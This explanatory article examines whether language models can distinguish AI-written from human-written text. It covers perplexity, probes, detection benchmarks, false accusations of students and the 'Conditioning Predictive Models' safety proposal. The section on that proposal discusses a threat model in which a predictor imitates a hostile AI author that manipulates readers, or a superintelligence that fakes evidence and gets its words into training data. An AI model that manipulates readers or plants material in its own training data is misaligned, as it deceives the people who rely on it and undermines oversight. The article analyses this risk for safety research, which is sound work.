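# Whether language models can tell AI-written text from human-written text

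## What it means for a language model to tell AI text from human text

Telling AI text from human text means inferring from the words alone whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Teachers, editors and website moderators want to do this, and much of the research has gone into building detectors for them. A narrower question is whether language models themselves detect what sort of author wrote a passage they read, and what changes in the model as a result. The answer depends on the kind of model and on what counts as telling the two apart.

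### Base models and assistants

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During pretraining, its developer runs it on an enormous collection of text and repeatedly adjusts the network to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. To generate text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

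A model with only this training is a base model. It has no fixed voice and continues whatever text it is given, whether a court judgment or a quarrel on a forum. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes this as the ability to play different characters by predicting what each would say. Pretraining gives a model no reason to notice its own output, because the model never encounters the consequences of anything it writes, as *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) points out.

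In post-training, which comes next, developers train the model further on selected conversations and reward it for answers that score well on human preferences or against a written specification. The resulting assistant-tuned model, such as a chatbot, answers by default as one particular character, the Assistant. Post-training normally adjusts only the model's predictions of the Assistant's words, but it sometimes changes predictions of the user's words too. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) describes a test in which a user's coin toss decides whether the model gets a harmless task or a harmful one. The base version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the two sides about equal probability, while the post-trained version puts substantially more on whichever side leads to the harmless task. A result from a base model therefore may not hold for the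 chatbot built on it.

Some researchers regard a language model purely as a predictor of what text would appear in its training data. One proposal for using predictors safely relies on requesting only text that humans wrote. But if the model can infer from a passage that its author is an AI, it may predict what an AI would write next, even if the request specified a human author.

### Surprise, entropy and perplexity

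A model's probabilities also provide a score for text that someone else wrote. One runs the passage through the model and reads off, at each position, the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The surprise of that token is the negative logarithm of the probability. A token that the model was certain of has a surprise of 0, and the figure grows without limit as the probability shrinks. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Here is the sentence "The kettle boiled dry.", with invented probabilities:

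| Token | Probability | Surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| kettle | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| boiled | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| dry | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The average surprise is 2.35 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of that average; for a text of $n$ tokens whose surprises are $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n$,

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{(s_1 + s_2 + \cdots + s_n)/n},$$

which for the kettle comes to about 10.5. Roughly speaking, the model was as unsure as if it had faced ten or eleven equally likely tokens at every step. (Most of that is the kettle's fault. Few sentences that begin with "The" go on to kettles.)

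Entropy is the average surprise expected from the next token before it appears, assuming the token is drawn from the model's probabilities, as it is when the model itself is writing. Suppose that after "The kettle boiled" the model gives 0.5 to a full stop, 0.25 to "dry" and 0.25 to "over". Weighting each surprise by its probability gives an entropy of 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.25 × 1.39 + 0.25 × 1.39, or 1.04 nats. When the model gives one token a probability close to 1, the entropy is close to zero.

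Machine text tends to score low on perplexity. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) used GPT-2 Small, a base model from 2019, to measure the perplexity of answers by people and by ChatGPT. The median was 44.31 for the human answers and 11.35 for ChatGPT's. That version of ChatGPT is now several generations old, so these numbers are more useful as an illustration of perplexity than as a description of current models.

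### Four senses of "can tell"

The simplest test is to show the model a passage, ask whether a human or an AI wrote it, and score the answer. But a wrong answer may have more to do with the question than with the passage. Baidya and colleagues found that Llama-2-13b-chat, an assistant-tuned model from Meta, was heavily biased towards answering "no" regardless of the text. They reversed the wording of the question, subtracted the bias, and got substantially better results from the same model.

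A model's probabilities may also separate the two kinds of text without anyone asking the model to classify them. Asking GPT-2 Small directly is no use, since it mostly responds to a question with more text in the same style. Yet its perplexities sorted the answers well, with an AUROC of about 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the same researchers directly asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much newer and larger assistant-tuned model, about texts from the same collection, its AUROC was about 0.73. In the GPT-2 case, however, the model only supplies numbers, and a person draws the conclusion, already knowing that low perplexity suggests AI text.

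Researchers can also study the model's activations, the values it computes at each layer to make a prediction. They can record the activations for texts labelled as AI-written or human-written, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from them. If the probe works on new texts, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of text, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information.

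Lastly, a model may behave differently when it reads one kind of text, even if it doesn't report which kind it is reading. Asvin G. and Lindsey had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read answers to the same 20 prompts, some its own and some by four other assistant-tuned models, and measured the entropy of its predictions as it read. Entropy was clearly lowest on the model's own answers, while the corresponding base model showed no such gap. Researchers call a model's own text on-policy when the model reads it in the same role in which it wrote it. Entropy and perplexity are both calculated from the model's probabilities, but entropy measures how uncertain the model is about what comes next, whereas perplexity measures how unlikely the model finds the text already on the page.

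A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Quaremba, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on human-written and machine-generated opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. The average log-probability that Llama-3-8B gave to the tokens, which is perplexity in another form, reached an AUROC of 0.521, barely above chance. Probes on the same model's activations reached 0.971, so the activations contained information distinguishing the two kinds of text that the average log-probability missed. The probes had some advantage because they learned from labelled examples, which the log-probability method did not use. However, they did not need many. On the datasets where the researchers varied the number of examples, 10 to 100 brought the probes close to their best performance.

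A model's answers and its behavior can also depend on different internal mechanisms. Asvin G. and Lindsey inserted the first few words of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answer themselves, then asked the model whether someone had done so. It could often answer correctly, but the information it used lay outside the internal representations of surprise and entropy they had identified, including the one that influences how confident its predictions are. A model could therefore lose the ability to report that a passage is unfamiliar and still react to it, or the reverse.

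### Human, machine, self or a named person

"Who wrote this?" covers at least three questions. The first is whether the author is a human or an AI. The second is whether the model reading the text also wrote it (self-recognition). The third is which particular individual wrote it.

Skill at one of these tasks does not guarantee skill at the others. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave current models one text at a time, with no web access and no list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but it never named the exact model when that model dated from 2026. So a model can attribute a text to its own model family without recognising it as its own. Naming a human author depends instead on how much of that person's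 writing the model has probably seen in training. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 55% of some 15,000 unpublished reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, while Opus 5.5 did not identify the writer of any of the 91 stories by authors it did not know.

It is easy to confuse whether a model can detect AI text with whether it can recognize its own. Baidya and colleagues conclude that "A model cannot reliably detect its own outputs" because Mistral-7B-Instruct did no better than chance at separating human answers from AI answers it had written. The experiment did not test whether Mistral could tell its own text from that of other models. The conclusion also rests on one small model.

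Earlier experiments found that some post-trained models can identify their own output and that base models cannot. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) argues that these models are recognising the Assistant, the character that post-training shaped, and that this character is the model's self insofar as it has one.

### AI-written and AI-edited text

A chatbot may write a student's entire essay or only tidy up one the student wrote. Desai and colleagues therefore judge prose and ideas separately, which also covers people who write up a model's ideas in their own words. Their benchmarks count human text as AI prose if a model has edited it at all. In one of the datasets, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram, a commercial detector whose maker employs one of the paper's authors, labels a text AI-assisted only if the editing passes a threshold. The researchers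 did not score Pangram on edited texts because its standard differs from theirs.

There is no obviously right threshold for how much AI-written text makes a document AI text. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, recorded 99 people as they wrote, usually with help from a language model, and logged which words came from whom. On average, about half of each text came from the AI. If 30% of an essay's tokens came from the AI, the essay would count as AI text under a 10% threshold but as human text under a 50% threshold. Much of what is counted as detector error on mixed writing is disagreement about where to set this threshold. Quaremba and colleagues have some evidence that activations reflect a scale rather than two categories. They trained their probes only on texts labelled human or machine, yet the probes' scores rose with the amount of AI editing.

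Fully AI-written text is a cleaner test of what a model can infer about a text's author than human text rewritten by AI. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, separates the two by comparing each with the same set of human originals.

### Measuring success

Accuracy is the share of texts that a detector labels correctly, and it can mislead when one kind of text is rare. If people wrote 900 of 1,000 essays, a program that labels every essay as human is 90% accurate but detects none of the AI-written ones. To avoid this problem, Desai and colleagues average accuracy over their four combinations of prose and ideas, so that each counts equally. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that the detector labels as AI-written, which is the more serious kind of mistake.

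A school might run those 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, through a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. It would flag 95 AI essays and 45 of the 900 human essays, so nearly a third of the 140 accused students would have written their own work. The share of false flags rises as AI essays become rarer, even though the detector's accuracy stays at 95%. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), an evaluation of detectors on Kazakh text, considers a case where AI wrote 5% of submissions. With the school's detector, exactly half of all flags would then be false. Lowering the false-positive rate helps far more than catching the last few AI essays. At a 1% rate, the school would have 9 false flags instead of 45.

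AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it needs no cut-off and does not depend on how common AI text is. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate human text as more likely to be AI-written than AI text. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, one widely downloaded detector scored 0.292 on the Kazakh passages and flagged 81.4% of the human ones. A detector with a high AUROC can also flag human text. Another detector in the paper had an AUROC of 0.998 but flagged 7.6% of human passages at its default cut-off. *ARB* emphasizes the share of AI texts that a detector catches at a false-positive rate of 1%, because a detector with a respectable AUROC may catch almost none under that limit.

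## The proposal to ask a predictor only for human writing

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues propose getting useful work safely from a very capable predictor by giving it contexts in which the text that follows would come from humans. They use a small demonstration to introduce the risk that it will predict AI-written text anyway.

They gave text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 series, the heading "The future of AI" and let it write. It produced five bland paragraphs about jobs, misuse and the importance of staying informed. To the opening "This article was written by", placed after the last paragraph, it supplied the words "an AI writer". When the same opening came directly under the heading, before there was any article to judge, the model answered "Sophia". (Sophia is also the name of a well-known humanoid robot, so even this answer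 may not mean a human.)

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the model had classified its own article as the kind an AI writes. They also give reasons for caution. Text-davinci-002 was not a base model but had been tuned by OpenAI to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI. The statement of authorship also came at the very end of the article, and statements in that position may appear mostly in AI-written articles. When the researchers later tried to reproduce their samples, they got different text, apparently because the model had changed.

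They ran the model at temperature zero, where it always outputs its most probable token. They conclude that the model put most of its probability on an AI author, but temperature zero shows only which token was most probable at each step, not how probable it was. This is one sample, on the topic of AI, from a model that is now very old, so it illustrates the worry but is weak evidence for it.

### Why the predicted author should be human

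A pure predictor has no aims of its own, so whether its output is safe depends on whose writing it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues think that articles written only by humans, even unusual ones, are probably fairly safe to read, but that readers can't assume the same of articles written by AI systems, especially future ones.

The running example is a request for a full solution to the AI alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems that reliably do what people want. If the predictor puts most of its probability on a hostile AI having written such a document to manipulate its readers, then an accurate prediction is a manipulative document. This can be dangerous even if the predictor is not superintelligent, just as it would be unwise to take advice from a human researcher who was trying as hard as possible to give the advice a hostile superintelligence would give. The training data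 also does not need to contain any writing by a hostile AI, as long as the predictor can represent the possibility that one exists.

Conditioning can change what kind of document a model predicts. The researchers gave the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" to text-davinci-003, a close relative of the first model, and it began by writing that no single solution exists. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the heading, after the AI safety research group ARC, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. They point out that an article claiming to solve alignment may not be the model's best attempt at solving it.

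The ARC example also shows the limits of the method. Users can put into a predictor's context only things that could appear in its data, which Hubinger and colleagues compare to the view from a camera. A user can give the predictor a camera image of a diamond in a vault but not the fact that the diamond is there, because a thief may have put a screen in front of the lens. Similarly, a user can supply the words "written by a human" but not the fact that a human wrote the text, so the predictor has to treat the words as evidence.

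### Why AI authors become more probable

Hubinger and colleagues expect the human hypothesis to become less likely as AI improves, for two reasons. The simpler one is that AI systems will write more of the internet, so any given document in the training data is more likely to be AI-written.

The other reason is that high quality can itself be evidence of an AI author. In 1990, two exceptional humans had most likely played any exceptionally strong game of chess. By 2022, an AI had almost certainly played any sufficiently strong game. The same shift happens in other kinds of work as AI systems overtake people at them. This is awkward for the proposal, because people would turn to a powerful predictor precisely for work that humans rarely produce. A request for the best alignment research ever written may be much stronger evidence of an AI author than a request for an ordinary essay.

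An AI author could be a harmless chatbot or a hostile superintelligence. A predictor that takes its context for chatbot prose will most likely continue with more chatbot prose, so the danger arises only if it predicts a malign AI author. Hubinger and colleagues consider making that less likely by describing a world in which developers build AI systems only by methods thought to be safe. They prefer this as a backstop because it requires a good idea of which methods are safe, and they don't think anyone has one.

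### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine these pieces of evidence. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose AI systems write 5% of documents of a certain kind, so that the odds of an AI author are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, before the predictor has read anything. The context then contains an excellent text, of a kind 100 times likelier to come from an AI than from a human. To update the odds, one multiplies them by that factor:

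$$\frac{P(\text{AI}\mid\text{text})}{P(\text{human}\mid\text{text})}=\frac{P(\text{AI})}{P(\text{human})}\times\frac{P(\text{text}\mid\text{AI})}{P(\text{text}\mid\text{human})}=\frac{5}{95}\times 100\approx 5.3$$

Odds of 5.3 to 1 in favor of an AI author are a probability of about 84%. The user then adds a label, "written by a human". If such labels are 100 times as common on human texts as on AI texts, the label divides the odds by 100 and the probability of an AI author returns to 5%. Five more paragraphs follow, each three times as likely to come from an AI as from a human.

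| Evidence added | Odds, AI to human | Probability of an AI author |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Excellent text | 100 to 19 | 84% |
| "Written by a human" | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| First paragraph | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| Second paragraph | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| Third paragraph | 27 to 19 | 59% |
| Fourth paragraph | 81 to 19 | 81% |
| Fifth paragraph | 243 to 19 | 93% |

The label cancels the evidence of the excellent text completely, but it counts only once, whereas every new paragraph counts again. By the third paragraph an AI is once more the likelier author. (Multiplying like this assumes that each paragraph brings fresh evidence. If all five merely repeat one verbal habit, together they are worth much less than a factor of 243.)

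The predictor forecasts a mixture of what each type of author would write next, weighted by how probable that author is. The mixture is almost entirely human writing when the probability of an AI author is 5%, and almost entirely AI writing when it is 93%, even though the label is still at the top of the page.

A user might paste in the AI-like paragraphs, or the predictor might write them itself. A perfect predictor would not drift towards an AI author on average, because with the odds of an AI author at 1 to 19, it would mostly write typically human paragraphs. The drift requires a model that is better at recognising human writing than at imitating it, which Hubinger and colleagues think is more likely.

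### The label and the predictor's skill

The proposal therefore faces a dilemma. If the predictor has learned no difference between human and AI writing, the label "written by a human" will not change its predictions, and it will keep producing whatever mixture its training data contained. If the predictor infers author type well, it can use the label, but it can also detect when the text contradicts the label.

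An ideal predictor that can write differently for human and AI authors can also tell their writing apart. To write differently for them, it must give a paragraph one probability if the author is human and another if the author is an AI. The ratio of those two probabilities is the factor of three in the table, and it is also the predictor's evidence against the author label.

How much this matters depends on how strongly the predictor treats the label as evidence of a document's origin, and developers have some control over that. Hubinger and colleagues suggest attaching genuine metadata, such as a web address and a date, to every training document so that users can request a document from a particular reliable source. Developers would commit, as visibly as possible, to never training on false metadata. Users could still attach an invented address after training, because ideally the predictor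 would have learned only how the training data was produced.

The same method could apply to a label for author type. Suppose every human text carried the label and only one in 100,000 AI texts did. In the invented example, the probability of an AI author after all five paragraphs would be about 1.3% instead of 93%, but four more paragraphs of the same kind would raise it to about 50%. Labels this accurate would also be hard to produce, because someone would first have to find out who wrote millions of documents.

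### Keeping AI authors out of the prediction

Developers could instead remove AI-written text from the training data. The data would still include human writing about AI systems, and the predictor might learn that its data only ever contains human writing. This would avoid the dilemma, since there would be no AI authors for a label to rule out. Hubinger and colleagues warn that if any AI text slips through, a model that never predicts AI text will no longer fit the data. They add that nobody knows how to control what a model learns about how its data was collected, and that a superintelligence that wanted its words in the data could get people to write them.

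Training only on documents from before AI text became common makes the filtering easier but discards all the recent data. If developers keep the recent data and ask about an altered past instead, the predictor's training data will include what really happened. If a user describes a nuclear war in 2020 to a model trained on data up to 2022, the model may predict text from a work of fiction or an elaborate deception.

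Another approach is to describe a world in which advanced AI is unlikely. The researchers suggest a disaster that destroys chip factories, or even a nuclear war after which surviving AI safety researchers continue their work for many years. But if the event is too improbable, the predictor may treat the evidence for it as fake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a hostile superintelligence already existing, one that can fake any evidence and knows what evidence users would supply. If the context describes a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 10,000, fakery is about ten times as likely as the catastrophe. Describing an event less probable than the existence of such an AI therefore makes matters worse, because fakery becomes the more likely explanation.

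Hubinger and colleagues also consider asking for less advanced work. In the worked example, a text only twice as likely to come from an AI as from a human would raise the probability of an AI author from 5% to about 10%, rather than to 84%, so the label would need to counter much less evidence. They suggest trying increasingly improbable contexts and stopping when the results no longer improve, because a request beyond the model's abilities adds risk without any benefit. They accept that conditioning is limited in any case, because work that no conceivable group of humans could produce will indicate an AI author however carefully the user words the request.

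The proposal is therefore useful only in a fairly narrow range of ability, above what a typical person can do and below what the best imaginable group of people could do. Even in that range, it works only if the predictor predicts a human author.

### Whether real models infer an author

The reasoning above assumes that the model keeps a running estimate of who wrote the text, but a real network may not. It may have learned only that certain phrases follow others, and it can continue a bland article in the same style without representing the writer. Even "an AI writer" might be a stock ending for articles about AI.

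Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues also published the paper as a series of seven online posts, and a reader of the first raised a version of this objection. The post describes a predictor as a network of hidden facts about the world, which the model uses to work back from a text to its probable causes. The reader called this an extremely strong claim and doubted it. The reply conceded that the model probably does not literally do this and called the inference and the network "just conceptual handles for thinking about how a predictor might work".

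That is a reasonable defence of the framework, but it weakens any precise conclusion drawn from it. If a model only roughly resembles a Bayesian reasoner, it might give a label far more weight than the evidence justifies, and then the dilemma is milder than calculated. Or it might give little weight to a label several pages back and copy the style of the latest paragraph. AI-like text would then lead to more AI-like text without the model inferring anything about the author, and the user would be no better off.

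The paper's main reply concerns more capable models. Hubinger and colleagues set aside the possibility that a model able to do a wide range of tasks at human level is a loose collection of rules of thumb, because predicting people well should require some of the goal-directed reasoning that people do. They also doubt that such a model could imitate writers one at a time without representing their surroundings, since what people write depends on those surroundings. These are plausible arguments that a strong predictor needs a detailed model of the world. It is less clear that that model would include a separate estimate of author type, or that a label would affect the estimate as Bayes' rule prescribes.

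A model has at least some incentive to learn to recognise AI-written text. In a comment on the fourth post, Jacob Pfau questioned the claim that pretraining gives a model little reason to understand its own place in the world. Hubinger, who posts as evhub, answered that such understanding does help in pretraining, though less than in training where the model acts in the world. He pointed to a list of ways it could improve predictions, including modelling how people selected the data, predicting other AI systems, and predicting the model's own output where it appears in the training text. Recognising an AI author would help with the last two.

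Hubinger and colleagues say they are quite uncertain how a model turns its understanding of the world into predictions, and they expect the answer to come from examining models' internals rather than from theory. Experiments can also test whether telling a model that the author is human changes its writing.

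## Chatbots asked whether a passage was written by AI

In May 2023, an agriculture instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted his students' final assignments into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. According to NBC News' *College instructor put on blast for accusing students of using ChatGPT* (2023), he said he had tested each paper twice and the chatbot had claimed to have written every one. He told the class everyone would get an "X", meaning incomplete. In his email, quoted by the Sun Journal, he added that students flagged for cheating had received a zero.

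Rolling Stone's *Professor Flunks All His Students* (2023) repeated a claim by one student's partner that seniors had been temporarily denied their diplomas. Texas A&M University-Commerce replied that nobody had failed the class or been barred from graduating over the matter. By then, several students had been cleared, and one had admitted using ChatGPT in the course. The instructor later reversed his position, according to *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023) from KETR, the local public radio station.

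ChatGPT may have been right about the student who confessed. A program that labels every paper as AI-written will catch every student who cheated, but the label isn't evidence against any student, because honest students' papers get it too.

OpenAI's *Can I ask ChatGPT if it wrote something?* calls the chatbot's answers to such questions "random" and says they "have no basis in fact". Business Today (2023) was quoting the same advice to teachers by September 2023. "Random" does not describe the Texas case well, because ChatGPT's answers there were consistent. If it had tossed a coin twice for each of ten papers, it would have said yes all twenty times only about once in a million tries. The answers were useless because they apparently did not depend on the paper. A later version of OpenAI's advice says only that the answers "are not reliable evidence of authorship", which fits the Texas case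 better.

### No record of past output

A chatbot's network does not change as it writes, so nothing about an essay it produced remains in the model after the conversation ends. When someone pastes that essay into a new conversation, the model receives only the essay and the question. The company may keep logs of old conversations and could search them, but the model does not use them when it answers. Some newer chatbots can look up a user's own earlier chats, but this does not help a teacher check a student's essay, because the student's chats are in the student's account.

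The model therefore has to judge from the text alone, as a human reader would. OpenAI is right that ChatGPT has no knowledge of what it generated, in the sense of a record. Its further claim that ChatGPT has no knowledge of what could be AI-generated is much stronger. A model might have learned what machine prose looks like, and only experiments can show how well. (Whether it can also recognise its own writing is a separate matter.)

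### Response bias and inability

A detector can do badly because it cannot tell the texts apart, or because it strongly favours one answer. Suppose that five detectors each label 100 human passages and 100 AI passages, with these invented results:

| Detector | Human passages labelled human | AI passages labelled AI | Correct out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "AI" | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always answers "human" | 100 | 0 | 100 |
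| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Some skill, rarely answers "AI" | 98 | 40 | 138 |
| Same skill, no bias | 82 | 82 | 164 |

A detector that always answers "human" would get a perfect score on a test that used only human passages, even though its answers are as uninformative as coin tosses. The reluctant detector, which answers "AI" for 40% of AI passages and only 2% of human ones, would score 98 out of 100 on the same test. Its answers are informative because it answers "AI" more often for AI passages than for human ones, but a test without AI passages can't measure that difference.

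Suppose the last two detectors each score passages for how machine-like they are, and the scores of human and AI passages form two equally wide bell curves. Both detectors then have an AUROC of about 0.90, so they separate the two kinds of text equally well. They differ only in the score at which they start answering "AI". Lowering the stricter detector's cut-off to match the other's would catch 42 more AI passages but also wrongly flag 16 more human ones. Changing the cut-off would not help a detector that gives both kinds of text the same scores.

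### Yes/no questions and reversed wording

Baidya and colleagues asked seven assistant-tuned models, from TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, whether passages were written by AI. The passages were answers to questions, shown without the questions. In one collection the AI answers came from ChatGPT, and in the other from Mistral-7B. The researchers matched human and AI answers to within 20% in length, so that length would not reveal which were written by AI.

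They told six of the models to reply with one word, yes or no. Instead of collecting the replies, they read off the model's raw scores, called logits, for "yes" and "no" as the next token. If these are $y$ and $n$, then considering only those two words,

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+e^{n}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,n-y}}.$$

This makes a habitual answer easy to spot and partly to correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit for "no" is usually 3 points higher than the logit for "yes", whatever the passage. If the gap is 2 points on one passage and 4 on another, the probabilities of "yes" are 12% and 2%, so the model answers "no" both times. Subtracting the usual gap of 3 changes the probabilities to 73% and 27%, so the answer is "yes" for the first passage and "no" for the second. For the models with at least 7 billion parameters, the researchers estimated the usual logits by averaging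 over 50 prompts containing real texts.

They also reversed the question for some models, from "Was this text generated by an AI language model?" to "Was this text written by a human?" A model that answers "no" regardless of the text labels everything human under the first wording and everything AI under the second, so reversing the question only changes which kind of text it mislabels.

In the original version of the experiment, Llama-2-13b-chat had AUROCs between 0.363 and 0.705. With both corrections, its AUROC on the yes/no question was 0.81 for both collections. Baidya and colleagues credit the two corrections together, but one of them subtracts the same amounts from every passage's logits. This leaves the passages in the same order, so it can improve accuracy at a fixed cut-off but cannot raise AUROC. The better ranking must have come from the new wording or from some other change to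 the program, such as casting the model as a linguistics researcher studying writing styles.

A cleaner experiment would ask every model both ways and compare the answers. The researchers report only one wording per model. Llama-3.1-8B was asked the original question, while Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, was asked the reversed one. Without that comparison, their result for Mistral-7B is also harder to trust. They report an AUROC between 0.363 and 0.540 for detecting its own answers, but give no results table or settings. Guessing would score about 0.5, so a badly worded question might explain a score as low as 0.363 better than an inability to detect its own writing.

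A model's lean towards one answer can also change between collections of text. Llama-3.1-8B answered the same yes/no question about 500 texts from each of the two collections. In one, it missed 120 of ChatGPT's answers and wrongly flagged 48 human answers as AI-written. In the other, it missed 57 of Mistral's answers and wrongly flagged 106 human ones.

Qwen2.5-1.5B was biased towards answering "AI" and could barely tell the two kinds of text apart. Its scores clustered around 0.75 to 0.80, so it called nearly everything AI, and its AUROC was only 0.52, so no cut-off would have helped much. Qwen2.5-7B also leaned towards "AI" when it wrote out an analysis before its verdict. Out of 70 texts, it flagged 31 human answers and missed only 2 of ChatGPT's. But its AUROC was 0.64, and a better cut-off raised its accuracy from 51% to 66%.

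### Examples, written analysis and a rubric

Baidya and colleagues also tried adding a few labelled examples to the prompt, and asking for a written analysis before the verdict. The table lists AUROC for the ChatGPT collection first, then the Mistral collection.

| Model | Direct question | With labelled examples | With written analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.57 / 0.51 | 0.62 / 0.59 | not tested |
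| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.48 / 0.63 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.46 / 0.50 | 0.64 / 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 / 0.75 | 0.50 / 0.60 | 0.68 / 0.60 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.88 / 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.67 / 0.73 | 0.32 / 0.43 | 0.66 / 0.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini (rubric) | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.72 / 0.78 | 0.81 / 0.77 |

Every model with 7 billion or more parameters did worse when given labelled examples. Qwen2.5-14B's score fell to 0.32, well below guessing, so the examples did more than add noise. The researchers call examples harmful at every size, but TinyLlama, though still poor, improved on both collections.

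They also say that written analysis brings the largest and most consistent gains, but this is hard to reconcile with the table, where it helped Llama-2-13b-chat and hurt Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini. The two largest open models wrote analyses of only 30 texts per collection, so one changed verdict moves accuracy by more than three percentage points. The final score also did not always use the analysis. For Qwen2.5-14B, the scores for 11 of the 30 texts in the ChatGPT collection and 15 of the 30 in the Mistral collection combined the confidence the model stated in its analysis (weighted 0.6) with its yes/no score (weighted 0.4). The other texts got the yes/no score alone.

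The prompts may explain some of the differences. Llama-3.1-8B had to rate "personal voice" from 0 for strongly human to 10 for strongly AI, but the prompt described the feature only as things such as opinions, slang and typos. A model could reasonably give a passage full of slang a 10. Qwen2.5-14B was asked whether the text lacked such things, which makes the direction of the scale clear.

GPT-4o-mini never got a plain yes/no question. It had to rate the passage from 0 to 10 on seven features:

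- formulaic or hedging phrases
- covering every angle of the subject
- personal voice
- uniform vocabulary
- neat structure
- how precisely the text answers the apparent question
- telltale habits such as restating the question or ending with "I hope this helps"

The final score, out of 100, was the average of the seven ratings multiplied by 10. This method produced the benchmark's best results for a direct question, and Baidya and colleagues conclude that structured rubrics beat reading off "yes" and "no". But they compare GPT-4o-mini using the rubric with other models answering yes or no, so the better results may come from the model rather than the rubric. The rubric also lists signs that the researchers already associated with AI text, and the prompt includes a statement that AI-generated text is very common. The result therefore partly measures how well that list fits the writing of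 ChatGPT and Mistral-7B. Asking for a sentence of evidence before each rating lowered the AUROC on both collections, though this was tested on only 50 texts from each.

All these detectors are old or small by current standards, so the benchmark is better evidence of how much the wording matters than of what today's chatbots can do.

### Human text that AI rewrites in stages

*Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (Bsharat, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models on a harder task. The benchmark began with human-written student essays, government reports, news articles and scientific abstracts. An AI model then rewrote each document one sentence at a time, over eight stages. The first stage covered about 15% of the sentences, the fourth 50% and the last all of them. The edits started with light polishing, moved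 through paraphrase, changes of style, shortening and expansion, and returned to light polishing at the end.

Each stage started from the result of the previous one, so sentences chosen at the first stage were rewritten eight times, while those chosen at the last stage were rewritten only once.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 then labelled every sentence as human or AI, with their reasoning turned off or set to a minimum. The table shows the share of sentences that each model labelled AI, first in the untouched documents and then in the fully edited ones. An ideal detector would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second.

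| Model | Essays | Reports | News | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% → 38.4% | 2.4% → 15.3% | 0.1% → 19.5% | 1.4% → 22.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.9% → 43.1% | 0.2% → 22.9% | 0.2% → 25.8% | 13.9% → 45.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.8% → 64.3% | 3.6% → 30.7% | 8.1% → 27.3% | 46.8% → 71.7% |

GPT-5.4 correctly classified 97.6% to 99.9% of sentences in the untouched documents. But it labeled most sentences in the fully edited documents as human, from 62% in essays to 85% in reports. After the first stage of editing, it missed 99.9% of the edited sentences in news articles. Its overall accuracy on those articles was 83.1%, which a program that always answered "human" would have matched.

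SeqXGPT, a purpose-built detector that Bsharat and colleagues ran without retraining it on their data, almost always answered "human". On the abstracts, it correctly labelled 100% of untouched sentences but only 0.2% of fully edited ones. GPT-5.4 is more like the reluctant detector in the invented table. It labelled sentences AI more than 100 times as often in fully edited essays as in untouched ones. If half of a set of essay sentences were AI-edited and these rates held, about 99% of the sentences it labelled AI would have been edited, but so would about 38% of those it labelled human.

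On scientific abstracts, however, Claude Haiku labelled nearly half of the untouched sentences AI. Abstracts are formal and impersonal, which may make them look machine-written. Judged only by accuracy on human text, Haiku seems far worse at abstracts than GPT-5.4. But its rate of "AI" labels rose by 25 percentage points between untouched and fully edited abstracts, slightly more than GPT-5.4's 21. This doesn't mean Haiku is the better judge, because the rise depends on the model's cut-off for calling a sentence AI as well as on its skill. (The two skilled detectors in the invented table have the same information, but their rises are 38 and 64 points.) The models also gave a confidence for every sentence, which could have helped separate skill from reluctance to answer "AI", but the researchers scored only the labels.

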